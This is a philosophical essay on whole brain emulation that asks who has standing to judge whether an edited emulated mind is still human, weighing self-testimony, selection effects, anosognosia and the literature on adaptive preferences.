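# Who has standing to judge whether an edited mind is still human

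## What is being judged, and what gives a judge standing?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a human mind into software. Scientists would scan a person's brain, work out how its parts interact, and run a model of the brain on a computer. A model detailed enough to think and behave as that person would is called an *emulation* of them. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether it would be conscious, whether it would be the same person, and how cheap copies of skilled workers would affect an economy.

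An emulation would also be a file, and whoever controls a file can change it. An owner could remove the emulation's capacity for boredom or make it love its work, and an emulation with access to its own software could do the same to itself. An *edit* is a deliberate change to a mind's traits, desires or feelings, as opposed to a change caused by experience. Enough edits might leave something that is no longer a human mind. People could disagree about whether that had happened, and it isn't obvious whose verdict should count: the edited mind's, the original person's, or somebody else's.

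### How far emulation has come

Researchers use the word "emulation" more narrowly than most people do. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs. An emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either hold the trace of that memory or report that there was none.

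By this standard, some projects with ambitious names are not attempts at emulation. Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The "digital twin" will be a simulation because the project relies largely on magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot pick out single neurons. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, counts even large language models as brain simulators of a sort.

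Work on emulation itself is done in small animals. It starts from a *connectome*, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. Complete connectomes exist for worms and fruit flies. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a recent one, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives its size as 166,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000. They estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which price a human map would still cost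 around $100 billion.

A public dispute over how much of an animal such a map captures began in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive seemed to confirm online that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, responded by asking for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model follows a real fly's wiring, but it steers the body through a few chosen neurons and separate controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

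Neuroscientists at the University of Washington then built a deliberately absurd counterpart. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a network based on a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and trained the layers in between, and the fly walked. One reviewer objected that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so walking may be an unusually easy case. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat correct behavior as proof that the internal workings are correct.

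A stricter test came in October with *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one female fly and ran it, untrained, in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odor sources. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit, the figure fell to 18%. They also added a learning rule that weakens certain synapses while the fly forages, and the fly began to turn away from an odor it had approached before. For the fly to learn about one specific odor, they first had to turn down one class of connection by hand. The reversal came from simulated experience, not from an edit. But the new preference, if a fly model has preferences, consists of a set of connection strengths,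 and a programmer could enter the same values directly.

Nothing comparable exists for a mammal. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites researchers' estimate of 10 to 15 years for mapping a mouse brain. In it, Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for this kind of mapping at MIT, says the field has no consensus on what a "good enough" model would be. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) cites Sandberg's 2014 estimate of even odds of whole brain emulation by 2064, which he made before AI tools had cut the cost of tracing neurons to its present level.

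### Why anyone would edit an emulation

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what owners of emulations would have reason to do with them. People work much better at some moments than at others because they get tired, distracted, or bored with repetition. An owner could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, and it would go smoothly only if they did not object.

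The same freedom to copy and delete lets an owner experiment. The owner could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software itself to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most copies altered in this way to be impaired or mentally ill. A few would be more productive, and the owner would keep those.

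Owners could select for loyalty by the same method. They could subject a saved version to exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software directly, until they clearly understood its motives. Experience might still change a copy's values later, but copies that agreed to deletion after a limited time would be deleted before that happened.

This could happen even if no owner is cruel. If hardware costs less than a skilled emulation can earn, people will keep making copies until wages fall to the price of the hardware. At that point, even a modest advantage lets one *lineage* outbid the others for hardware to run on. A lineage is all the emulations copied from one scanned person, including their later edited versions. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman assumes fierce competition and technology that works as promised,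 and he grants that a strong enough global authority could stop the process. Without one, he warns, the outcome could be a population with "quite inhuman values, which humanity would consider a loss of intelligent life's potential".

The judge in that warning is "humanity." Elsewhere in the paper, it is previous generations of humans and emulations, who would find the new population devoid of value. Shulman doesn't argue that their opinion should outweigh that of the population itself, which would presumably think well of its own values.

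### Mara

Suppose that a bookkeeper named Mara agrees to a brain scan and that an accounting firm runs the emulation. At first the emulated Mara is much like the woman who lay in the scanner. She is careful, she is bored by the fortieth invoice, she would rather not stop existing at five o'clock, and she likes her employer well enough but likes her sister better. The firm tries out alterations on copies of her, keeps the copies that get through the most ledgers, and arrives at a version with three edits:

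- **Edit A:** repetitive work never bores her.
- **Edit B:** the prospect of deletion after a task does not distress her.
- **Edit C:** serving her employer is her strongest desire.

Each edit serves a purpose in Shulman's scheme, but some go much deeper than others. Many people would gladly accept edit A for an afternoon. Edit B produces an attitude that some people reach without being edited. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity matters and identity as such does not. On views like this, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's save is no worse than forgetting a night out. But edit B gives Mara this attitude without persuading her of anything. Edit C changes what she cares about most, so it affects nearly every choice she makes.

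The biological Mara may still be alive, and the firm may have kept a copy of the emulation from before the edits. Either is an *unedited original*. If asked, the edited Mara says she is glad of the changes and as human as she ever was, and she means it. A sincere statement like this is her *endorsement*.

Even the unedited copy may not match the woman exactly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that builders must decide how much biological detail is worth including, and that synapses missed in the reconstruction could erase or distort memories. They propose to measure fidelity by comparing an emulation's behavior with the original person's across a wide range of skills. Such tests would catch a botched scan, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the edited Mara is human, because every edit is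 a deliberate departure from the original and a lower score after edit C would show only that the edit had worked.

### Four questions about her

One can ask whether the edited Mara is the same person as the bookkeeper, whether she is human, whether she has *moral status* (whether what happens to her matters for her own sake), and whether her life is good for her. These questions are easy to confuse. Linssen and Koene suggest in a single paragraph that an emulated individual might claim human rights, would be a person like anyone else, and would keep the identity of whoever was scanned. The researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute also address different questions. Catherine Liang worries about a process that copies a mind while the original dies, which concerns identity. Alan Jasanoff asks what would give a virtual life satisfaction or purpose, which concerns welfare. When Caitlin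 Lienkaemper says that as thoughts on a computer she would not be "alive in a meaningful sense", she could be answering any of several questions.

The answers can vary independently. On identity, Shulman reports a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying that the person dies. Neither view implies anything about whether the result is human. Mara's sister, for example, is human but isn't Mara. And someone who thinks that a person survives gradual psychological change could hold that Mara survived all three edits but is no longer human. Mandelbaum similarly distinguishes whether copied wiring would yield a mind with a personality, intelligence and experience from whether it would yield the same person.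 An emulation project could produce a mind without preserving anyone.

Moral status does not depend on being human either. On most views, dogs have it because they can suffer. If the edited Mara can suffer, her employer has duties to her whether or not she is human. Calling her human would not give her feelings if she had none. Welfare is also separate from being human, since many humans lead bad lives, and edit A might make Mara's days more pleasant while making her less human.

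The remaining question matters partly for practical reasons. Laws and treaties assign rights to humans under that name, and some published definitions of extinction depend on whether our successors count as human. People also simply care about the answer. Someone could be sure that the edited Mara is happy and that her happiness matters, and still feel that the world would lose something if everyone became like her.

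### Five judges and two kinds of standing

The edited Mara is one candidate for judge, because she knows from the inside what her present life is like. Her unedited original is another, because she still has the feelings and desires that the edits removed. Biological humans can say that they are the clearest examples of what "human" means. A majority of emulations might claim to settle the matter for their own kind, if there is a fair way to count the votes of copies. The last candidate is *idealized reflection*, the judgment that a person or group would reach with full information, clear reasoning and enough time.

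Someone has *standing* to judge when their verdict counts, and it can count for two different reasons. One is *reliability*, which means that the judge is likely to be right. A radiologist has this kind of standing because she is better placed than her patient to tell whether a shadow on a scan is a tumor. The other is *entitlement*, which means that the decision belongs to the judge. The patient has this kind of standing because he may refuse the operation, even if he decides badly.

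In Mara's case the two can conflict. The firm's engineers have run the tests and read the software, so they may understand her motives better than she does. But hardly anyone would conclude that the firm should decide whether she is human, since it stands to gain from the answer. Conversely, one might think it's for Mara to say what she is, yet suspect that edit C has biased her answer.

Arguments about who should judge often confuse reliability with entitlement. "They edited her to say that" is an objection to the reliability of her judgment, while "It's her life" is a claim that she is entitled to judge. Both can be true, so neither rebuts the other. Which matters more depends on what kind of question "Is she human?" is.

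### What "human" could mean

On the first view, "human" names a biological fact, membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. On this view, only evidence can settle whether Mara is human, and we already have it. The emulated Mara has no cells and no body that grew from an embryo, so she wasn't human before edit A and isn't human after edit C. The edits don't affect the answer, and none of the five judges is needed. Whether an edited emulation is still human is a question only for someone who accepts that an unedited one can be human.

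One way to grant that is to treat the question as factual. A mind might be human if it works as human minds work, whatever it runs on. One could then investigate whether the edited Mara falls within the range of human variation, for example whether some people are never bored by repetition, or want nothing so much as to serve someone else, and whether that wanting operates in them as it does in her. The investigation would be hard. Mandelbaum argues that nobody has settled whether only a brain's wiring matters or its neurochemistry as well, and that for conscious experience the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true. But on this view nobody has a right to decide whether Mara is human, just as nobody has a right to decide the result of a blood test. Her endorsement is a piece of data, and the value of a vote depends on how much the voters know.

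The word "human" may also be partly evaluative. In 2013 the psychologists Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described *dual character concepts*, which people apply on two separate grounds, a set of concrete features and the values those features normally serve. "Scientist" is a standard example. If someone runs experiments all day but doesn't care whether the results are true, people will agree that she is clearly a scientist in one sense but not a scientist at all in another. "Human" seems to work somewhat like this, since we call a cruel act inhuman without doubting the species of the person who did it.

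If that is right, Mara may be human by her features, such as her bookkeeper's memories and her ordinary way of talking, but not by the values. A judge who thinks that directing one's own life is central to being human will say that edit C stopped her from directing hers. Another, who thinks devotion is among the best things humans are capable of, may see no loss, even if both judges have identical information. Reliability still matters if some people are better than others at recognizing what is valuable. If nobody is, the dispute is about whose values should govern, which is a matter of entitlement. Either way, the edited Mara is in an awkward position, because the firm has changed the values she would judge by.

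The third possibility is that no settled meaning covers the case and people are still working one out. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers use a word to press for a way of using it. They discuss Peter Ludlow's example of people arguing over whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the great athletes of the twentieth century. The people arguing know the facts about the horse but disagree about whether "athlete" should include animals. Their disagreement is real because the label carries a kind of honor. Similarly, the firm and Mara's sister might agree on every detail of the edits and still argue about whether Mara is human, because if she is, the firm may have no right to delete her.

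The argument is then over what people should use the word for. A court that has to protect emulations from abuse has a reason to define it broadly, while someone tracking what competition is doing to human minds has a reason to define it narrowly, so that the losses show up. Evidence still matters, because what each usage would lead to is a factual question. But who gets a say in defining a shared word is a question of entitlement. Mara has a strong claim to a say because her treatment depends on the outcome, and so do the people who already call themselves human and would have to live with the new usage.

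The negotiation view implies that defenders of slavery who denied that the people they enslaved were fully human were merely making a poor proposal about vocabulary. That description seems badly inadequate, because they were wrong. I think the view survives this objection, but only in a restricted form.

Every ordinary use of the word "human", biological or moral, already covered enslaved people, so there was nothing to negotiate. Negotiation makes sense only where existing usage doesn't settle whether the word applies, and it may well not settle this for software that has a bookkeeper's memories and puts her employer above her sister.

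## How much does the edited mind's own testimony show?

The edited Mara says she is glad of her edits and as human as she ever was. Her employer would like that to settle the matter. Her sister thinks it settles nothing, because the employer would have made sure Mara gave that answer whatever it had done to her. The sister is right about this answer, but her objection doesn't apply to everything else Mara might say.

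### Reasons to believe her

Mara knows what her days are like, and nobody else can find out without relying on her or on someone like her. The firm's engineers can read every connection strength in the emulation, but to learn which patterns of activity go with boredom, they would have to ask emulations when they were bored and match the answers to recordings of their activity. If the engineers then used such recordings to overrule Mara, they would be trusting other emulations' testimony over hers.

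People also have an authority over their own minds that comes from forming their attitudes rather than from observing themselves well. The philosopher Richard Moran describes it in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone asks whether you want to change jobs, you usually think about the jobs rather than look inward for a desire, and by making up your mind you form the attitude you report. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts an analyst's word that she resents a relative. She may have good evidence for the resentment, but she knows about it much as she might know about a stranger's, and she can't yet express it as her own view.

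When the edited Mara says she wants to serve the firm, she is expressing a desire she endorses. An engineer who replied "no, you don't" would probably be wrong. He would also be treating her as a specimen rather than as someone offering an opinion, so her claim to be heard rests partly on entitlement, not just on reliability.

A rule that an edited mind's word about itself never counts would invite what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*. As *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes it, this occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of Fricker's main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. Under such a rule, if Mara reported that she was miserable, the firm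 could dismiss her report as a software fault.

Under Fricker's definition, doubting a speaker on some point is not an injustice if the hearer has good evidence that she is unreliable on it. So Mara's critics need a reason that concerns how her answer came about, not just the fact that she is an emulation.

Moran's kind of authority also covers less than the firm needs, because it applies only to what Mara now thinks, wants and feels. When she says she is "as human as I ever was", she is comparing her present mind with an earlier one and implying that nothing essential has gone. She has her memories to go on, but edit A, which removed her boredom, may have changed how an old afternoon of invoices seems to her when she remembers it, so she could be sincere and still be wrong.

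### An answer that was coming anyway

Testimony supports a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact. The new odds that the claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the chance of hearing the testimony if the claim is true divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

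An edit is good, in this example, if it preserved what matters in the person, whatever that turns out to be, and bad if it didn't. Suppose that the two are equally likely before Mara speaks, and that when nobody has tried to influence the answer, minds endorse good edits 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) An endorsement is then three times as likely after a good edit, so if Mara endorses the edit, the odds that it was good go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

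Now suppose the firm tries to keep only versions that endorse their edits. Its screening isn't perfect, so the minds outsiders meet endorse good edits 99% of the time and bad edits 95% of the time. An endorsement is now only about 1.04 times as likely after a good edit as after a bad one.

| | Endorsement rate, good edit | Endorsement rate, bad edit | Probability of a good edit after an endorsement | Probability of a good edit after a complaint |
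|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Firm keeps endorsers | 99% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.17 |

A screened mind endorses its edit 97% of the time on average and complains 3% of the time, so an endorsement should hardly change anyone's view, while a complaint should change it a great deal. Screening makes complaints rare, but a complaint from a screened mind still counts against the edit almost as much as one from an unscreened mind.

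The firm could produce rates like these without threatening anyone. Suppose it has chosen a bad edit and tries it several times with slightly different settings, and each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a version that approves. The chance that at least one of nine attempts approves is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. Nine attempts is very few for Shulman's owners, who test thousands or millions of copies.

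This assumes that the firm responds to a complaint by trying the same edit again. It could instead abandon the edit. If it tried 100 different edits, half of them good, and dropped each one whose first recipient complained, it would keep about 45 good edits and 15 bad ones. Three-quarters of the edits it kept would be good, the same 0.75 as before. The firm's policy would be real evidence in favor of those edits, but the recipients' endorsements would add nothing further, since every edit the firm kept would have been endorsed.

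An outsider should therefore ask how many versions the firm discarded and what they said. If three versions of Mara complained before a fourth approved, and each answered independently, the odds that the edit was good would be 3 to 343, a probability of less than 1%. Copies of one woman would tend to answer alike, so the true figure would be less extreme. But the firm's deletion log would still be more informative than the testimony of the one version the firm chose to present.

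Selection is only one way to get an endorsement regardless of the facts. Edit C makes serving her employer Mara's strongest desire, and telling people that she likes her edits serves her employer. She would probably endorse edit C even if the firm had made a single copy and promised to keep it. (Whether giving her such a desire wrongs her is a separate matter.)

A defender of Mara might reply that upbringing does this to everyone. Parents raise children to share their values, and most people don't discount the children's approval of their upbringing once they grow up. But parents can't rerun a childhood until the child approves, and plenty of grown children complain, so the approval of the others is some evidence. Even in ordinary lives, philosophers are suspicious of contentment shaped by narrow options, which they call an adaptive preference.

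### Approval that anyone could predict

Some people who hope to become emulations have noticed that an emulation's opinion of emulation depends on who was scanned. Practitioners of *biostasis* preserve people after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and emulation is one proposed means of revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a questionnaire answered by 22 of the 46 practitioners invited. Sixteen at least leaned toward the view that emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and five at least leaned against it.

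One respondent commented that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would keep expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation", and that a faithful emulation of a doubter would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation, unless the doubter had accepted the idea beforehand.

The respondent introduced this with the slogan "Identity is as identity does" and didn't seem troubled by it. But if an enthusiast's emulation would say "it's still me" whether or not she had survived, its saying so is no evidence that she did. It is evidence that the scan was accurate, since a botched emulation might have lost her enthusiasm. A surprising answer would carry more information, though perhaps not about survival. For example, if a lifelong doubter's emulation woke up delighted, we should first check whether someone had edited it.

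In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) makes a prediction of this kind about a whole society. He describes an economy that runs on emulations, or "ems", with the low wages and short-lived copies that Shulman also expected. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, yet the book's summary says, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

Hanson expects this because, he says, productive people are happier. Employers can choose among scans of about 1,000 people and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, and competition sends most of the wages to the 1,000 most productive lineages. If he is right about productive people, employers who select for output will get happy workers without asking how they feel, and ems who call their lives good will mostly be telling the truth. However, the same competition would also favor workers who have bad lives and never think to complain,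 and an outsider could not tell the two groups apart by what they say.

Hanson's claim also concerns welfare, and an em could truthfully find it good to be an em without being human. He expects the changes to em minds to be limited, and thinks the most likely are weaker inclinations toward things such as art, sex or parenting. Someone who has lost most of her interest in art probably doesn't miss it. Hanson fairly asks readers to try hard to see the em world from its residents' point of view before they disown it. Readers who do so would learn how those lives feel to the residents, but not what the residents have stopped missing.

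AI developers already have to decide what to make of approval that they trained. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its AI model Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will endorse its values on reflection. They say that this would be good for Claude and that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle. Neither reason depends on the endorsement being evidence that the values are right. They also ask to hear about disagreement and acknowledge that Claude's reports about itself may be inaccurate. According to an online summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, one Claude model endorsed the document in all 25 of its answers, and each time it raised the circularity of asking a model to judge a document used to train it.

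### Patients who don't know what they have lost

Brain damage sometimes removes both an ability and the capacity to notice its loss. Some stroke patients who are paralyzed on one side of the body believe they can move normally. This lack of awareness of one's own impairment is called *anosognosia*. Babinski first described it in 1914, according to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*.

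Stroke patients are often unaware of their own paralysis or weakness. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found this unawareness in 33% to 58% of patients, and others that found it in 20% to 44%, depending on the time since the injury. Rates may be lower after damage to the left half of the brain. Three of the studies collected in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* found it in 23%, 14% and 15.8% of patients, though only three people had it in each of the last two studies.

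These patients aren't lying, and they may be right about their other problems. Several studies in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* looked at both weakness and *neglect*, a failure to attend to one side of space. In 2000, Jehkonen and colleagues tested 57 patients and found that ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, while the reverse was true of two. In 2004, Marcel and colleagues found that 12 of 42 patients with right-sided brain damage were unaware of their weakness, while 8 of 16 were unaware of their neglect.

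Edit A could have a similar effect. Along with boredom, it might remove the restlessness that makes a person ask whether a task is worth doing. Mara may need that restlessness to feel that something is missing. Without it, she would truthfully say that she felt no loss.

However, a doctor can show that a stroke patient is mistaken by asking him to raise the arm, while nobody has a test like that for whether Mara has lost something essential to being human. An observer who compares her to these patients may be assuming that she has. The patients are also wrong about whether an arm moves, which anyone can see, rather than about how things feel to them. And in most of these studies only a minority of patients were unaware, so even a brain injury usually left people able to report its effects.

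Doctors have evidence besides what the patient says. Some patients deny their paralysis but act in ways that show they register it. Mara's conduct could likewise count against her words, for instance if she called her work fascinating but rushed through it whenever nobody was checking. Researchers describe anosognosia as reversible within about three months of the stroke, so a patient may later be able to correct his own account. An edited file does not heal on its own, so Mara may never be able to correct her account.

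### What she can still tell us

Complaints remain mostly reliable as evidence even after screening, so the worst policy would be to discount everything that edited minds say about themselves. It isn't prejudice to give little weight to an endorsement that the mind would have made either way. But dismissing a complaint that the firm had tried to prevent, merely because it came from an edited mind, would be very close to the injustice Fricker describes.

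An edited mind's complaint can mislead. An emulation of someone who had always doubted emulation would object no matter how well the scan had gone, and a competitor could edit a mind to be discontented. Complaints deserve the most weight when the person's earlier opinions gave no reason to expect them and her makers wanted her to say she was content. A lack of complaints shows little if the makers choose which versions of her people can talk to.

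Mara's testimony is also stronger evidence on subjects that nobody tampered with. The firm adjusted her boredom, her attitude to deletion and her loyalty. It had no reason to touch her memories of her grandmother's kitchen, and it probably never screened her answers about them. If she says those memories have become vague, or that music no longer moves her, the firm didn't arrange for her to say so. A change to one part of a mind may well have side effects elsewhere, and reports like these might be the first sign of them. The stroke studies give this some support, because patients who were unaware of one deficit could be accurate about another.

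Asking Mara for descriptions instead of verdicts also helps. The question "Are you still human?" encourages her to give the approved answer. She may not connect her answer to "When did you last think about your sister?" with her employer's interests, and if she says "in March", other people can draw conclusions that she doesn't. The method has limits, since edit C gives her a motive to shade any answer she thinks could hurt the firm.

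Minds that nobody selected for their answers would give better evidence. Someone with no stake in the result could promise to keep a single copy of Mara and publish whatever she said, then apply edit A to her once. They could do the same with copies of fifty other people. They could also falsely tell some unedited copies that they had been edited. If those copies also said they were glad of the change, the edited copies' approval would count for less.

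An experimenter could replace the made-up endorsement rates in the example above with measured ones by making edits that everyone agrees are bad, such as removing a parent's ability to care about her children, and counting how many of the resulting minds approved. Since this would mean damaging people to see whether they noticed, the experiment would have to use milder losses. None of this would help much with edit C. A copy who wants above all to serve the firm has a reason to approve of that desire if she believes her approval is useful to the firm, whether or not anyone selected her.

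## When is contentment discounted in ordinary human lives?

Poverty, a bad marriage or a long illness can lead people to accept bad circumstances without anyone editing their minds. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about when outsiders may conclude that a contented person is worse off than she thinks. Health economists have a similar debate when deciding which treatments a health service should pay for. Their arguments bear most directly on Mara's edits A and B, which ended her boredom and her distress at deletion, because some people come to much the same attitudes without being edited.

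### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story against utilitarianism in a 1982 essay and again in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The utilitarians he criticized judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, they would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest would be an odd reason to deny him any.

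Elster called wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences. In his preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton considers the extreme case in which people could adapt to anything. Whatever a government did would then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy their wants would give it no guidance. Human beings don't adapt that completely, but an owner who can edit emulations might produce workers who do.

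Elster had no such objection to adapting on purpose. He calls it *character planning* when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can get. The Stoic knows that his options are limited and decides to shape his wants to fit them, whereas the fox's wants change without his choosing or noticing it.

It is hard to say why that difference matters. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, blames *covert influence*, meaning a cause of a preference that would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. He points out that an unconscious cause isn't enough, since nobody consciously decides to feel hungry. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience now wants ice cream and supposes that she just likes it. Once someone tells her about the frames, she may find her own reason for wanting it or disown the craving,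 but the frames can no longer explain her preference. The fox is in the same position, because he couldn't think "they're sour, and I believe that only because I can't reach them," whereas a character planner can explain his new wants openly.

If Mara had been sick of invoices and had asked the firm for edit A, that would have been character planning with better tools. Colburn would probably accept it, since he allows that a person may openly decide to hire someone whose methods work covertly. But the firm chose the edits, so his test depends on what happens when Mara finds out. If she learned that the firm had used edit A to remove her boredom, she probably still wouldn't be bored.

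Edit B is less clear. Suppose she says, as a follower of Derek Parfit might, that deletion doesn't trouble her because last night's save contains everything she cares about. She may believe this only because the firm removed her distress and she wanted an explanation for feeling calm. She passes the test if she still finds the argument sound once she knows this. Otherwise, the edit was a covert influence on her opinion.

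Colburn says that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, but he leaves open whether it is sufficient. It can't be sufficient, because a firm could edit Mara without asking and then tell her everything. That would meet the condition, but she still wouldn't have decided anything.

### What the contented person lacks

The economist Amartya Sen paid more attention to what people lacked than to whether they were content. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he drew on a health survey from an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most neglected people in the region. If deprived people learn to expect little, they will report little dissatisfaction, and a government that relies on their reports will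 overlook them.

Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, makes a similar objection by describing women in India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. She supported the children while her husband spent his earnings on himself, and she complained about neither arrangement because she thought neither could change. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and regarded the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with badly malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. They did not think they were malnourished until a government program persuaded them, and then they began protesting to local officials. If the program were judged by how satisfied the women were, it would count as a failure.

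Nussbaum thinks desires have some bearing on what is good, and it matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back. But she starts from a list of central capabilities, which are things a person should be able to do if she chooses, and she doesn't accept contentment as a reason for withholding them. She also thinks some adaptation is harmless. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) cites her example of children who give up hoping to fly and are better off for it.

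By these standards edit A may be acceptable. If the firm gives Mara free time and interesting things to do with it, she is able to play even if she rarely chooses to. Edit B looks worse because it makes her deletion bearable. Nussbaum's list includes being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length, and a mind that the firm deletes at five o'clock can't do that, however calm it feels. The firm could reply that an afternoon is a normal length for an emulation, and that wanting more is like a human wanting to fly. But this reply assumes that we should compare Mara with other emulations rather than with humans, so it can't help settle whether she is human.

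The philosopher Serene Khader gives more weight to whether the person herself might come to agree. A review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we believe she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

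Khader also warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. They mistake a choice among bad options for a wholehearted one, or an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, and they overlook trade-offs that other people have imposed. A woman who risks HIV rather than refuse her husband may be doing so to protect her income and physical safety, not because she is indifferent to infection. Khader allows that an adaptive preference can be rational, but the reviewer wonders why such a preference should then count as adaptive, since the fault seems to lie in the conditions.

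Her warnings apply to Mara's case. If Mara had accepted edit A because the firm would otherwise have deleted her, we could conclude that she wanted to go on existing, but not that she wanted to be immune to boredom. And people who have never had a backup may be too quick to pity someone who is calm about deletion.

### Wanting better all along

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that women like Jayamma adapted at all. She accuses Nussbaum of treating desire as something a person feels, such as a craving. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, so someone can prefer a thing without craving it. As a dieter, Baber no longer yearns for cheese, but she would eat it if it stopped making her gain weight. Jayamma doesn't yearn for a better job, but she would take one. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings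 to a home with them, and either to the street. She settled for the second because she thought the first was out of reach, and she left when her own family unexpectedly took her back.

If Baber is right, Jayamma is badly off by her own standards, and outsiders have mistaken her resignation for approval. Nobody would then need a list of capabilities to see what is wrong with her life.

Baber's distinction also allows two readings of edit A. The edit might have silenced Mara's boredom but left her preference for varied work in place, as dieting left Baber's preference for cheese. In that case Mara would take varied work if she could have it without giving up anything else, and the firm is depriving her of something she prefers. Or the edit might have removed the preference as well. Baber holds that satisfying preferences is the only thing valuable for its own sake, and that autonomy matters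 only as a means to it. On that view, if Mara really prefers invoices and gets them, she has no grounds for complaint.

Edit B has a similar ambiguity. Breakey defends people who drop a hopeless desire because it makes them miserable, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. He contrasts them with people who have learned helplessness, who still want something but no longer think their wants give anyone a reason to act. If Mara would like to see tomorrow but considers her wishes unimportant, she is in a much worse state than if she has lost the desire, but she would say "I don't mind" in both cases.

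According to Breakey, Donald Bruckner (2009) regards an adaptive preference as rational if its holder would endorse it after examining it, however she came by it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game, and taking it away would hurt her whatever her parents did. The edited Mara could say much the same about her calm or her patience with ledgers. If she would still approve of them after thinking it over, both would be rational by Bruckner's test.

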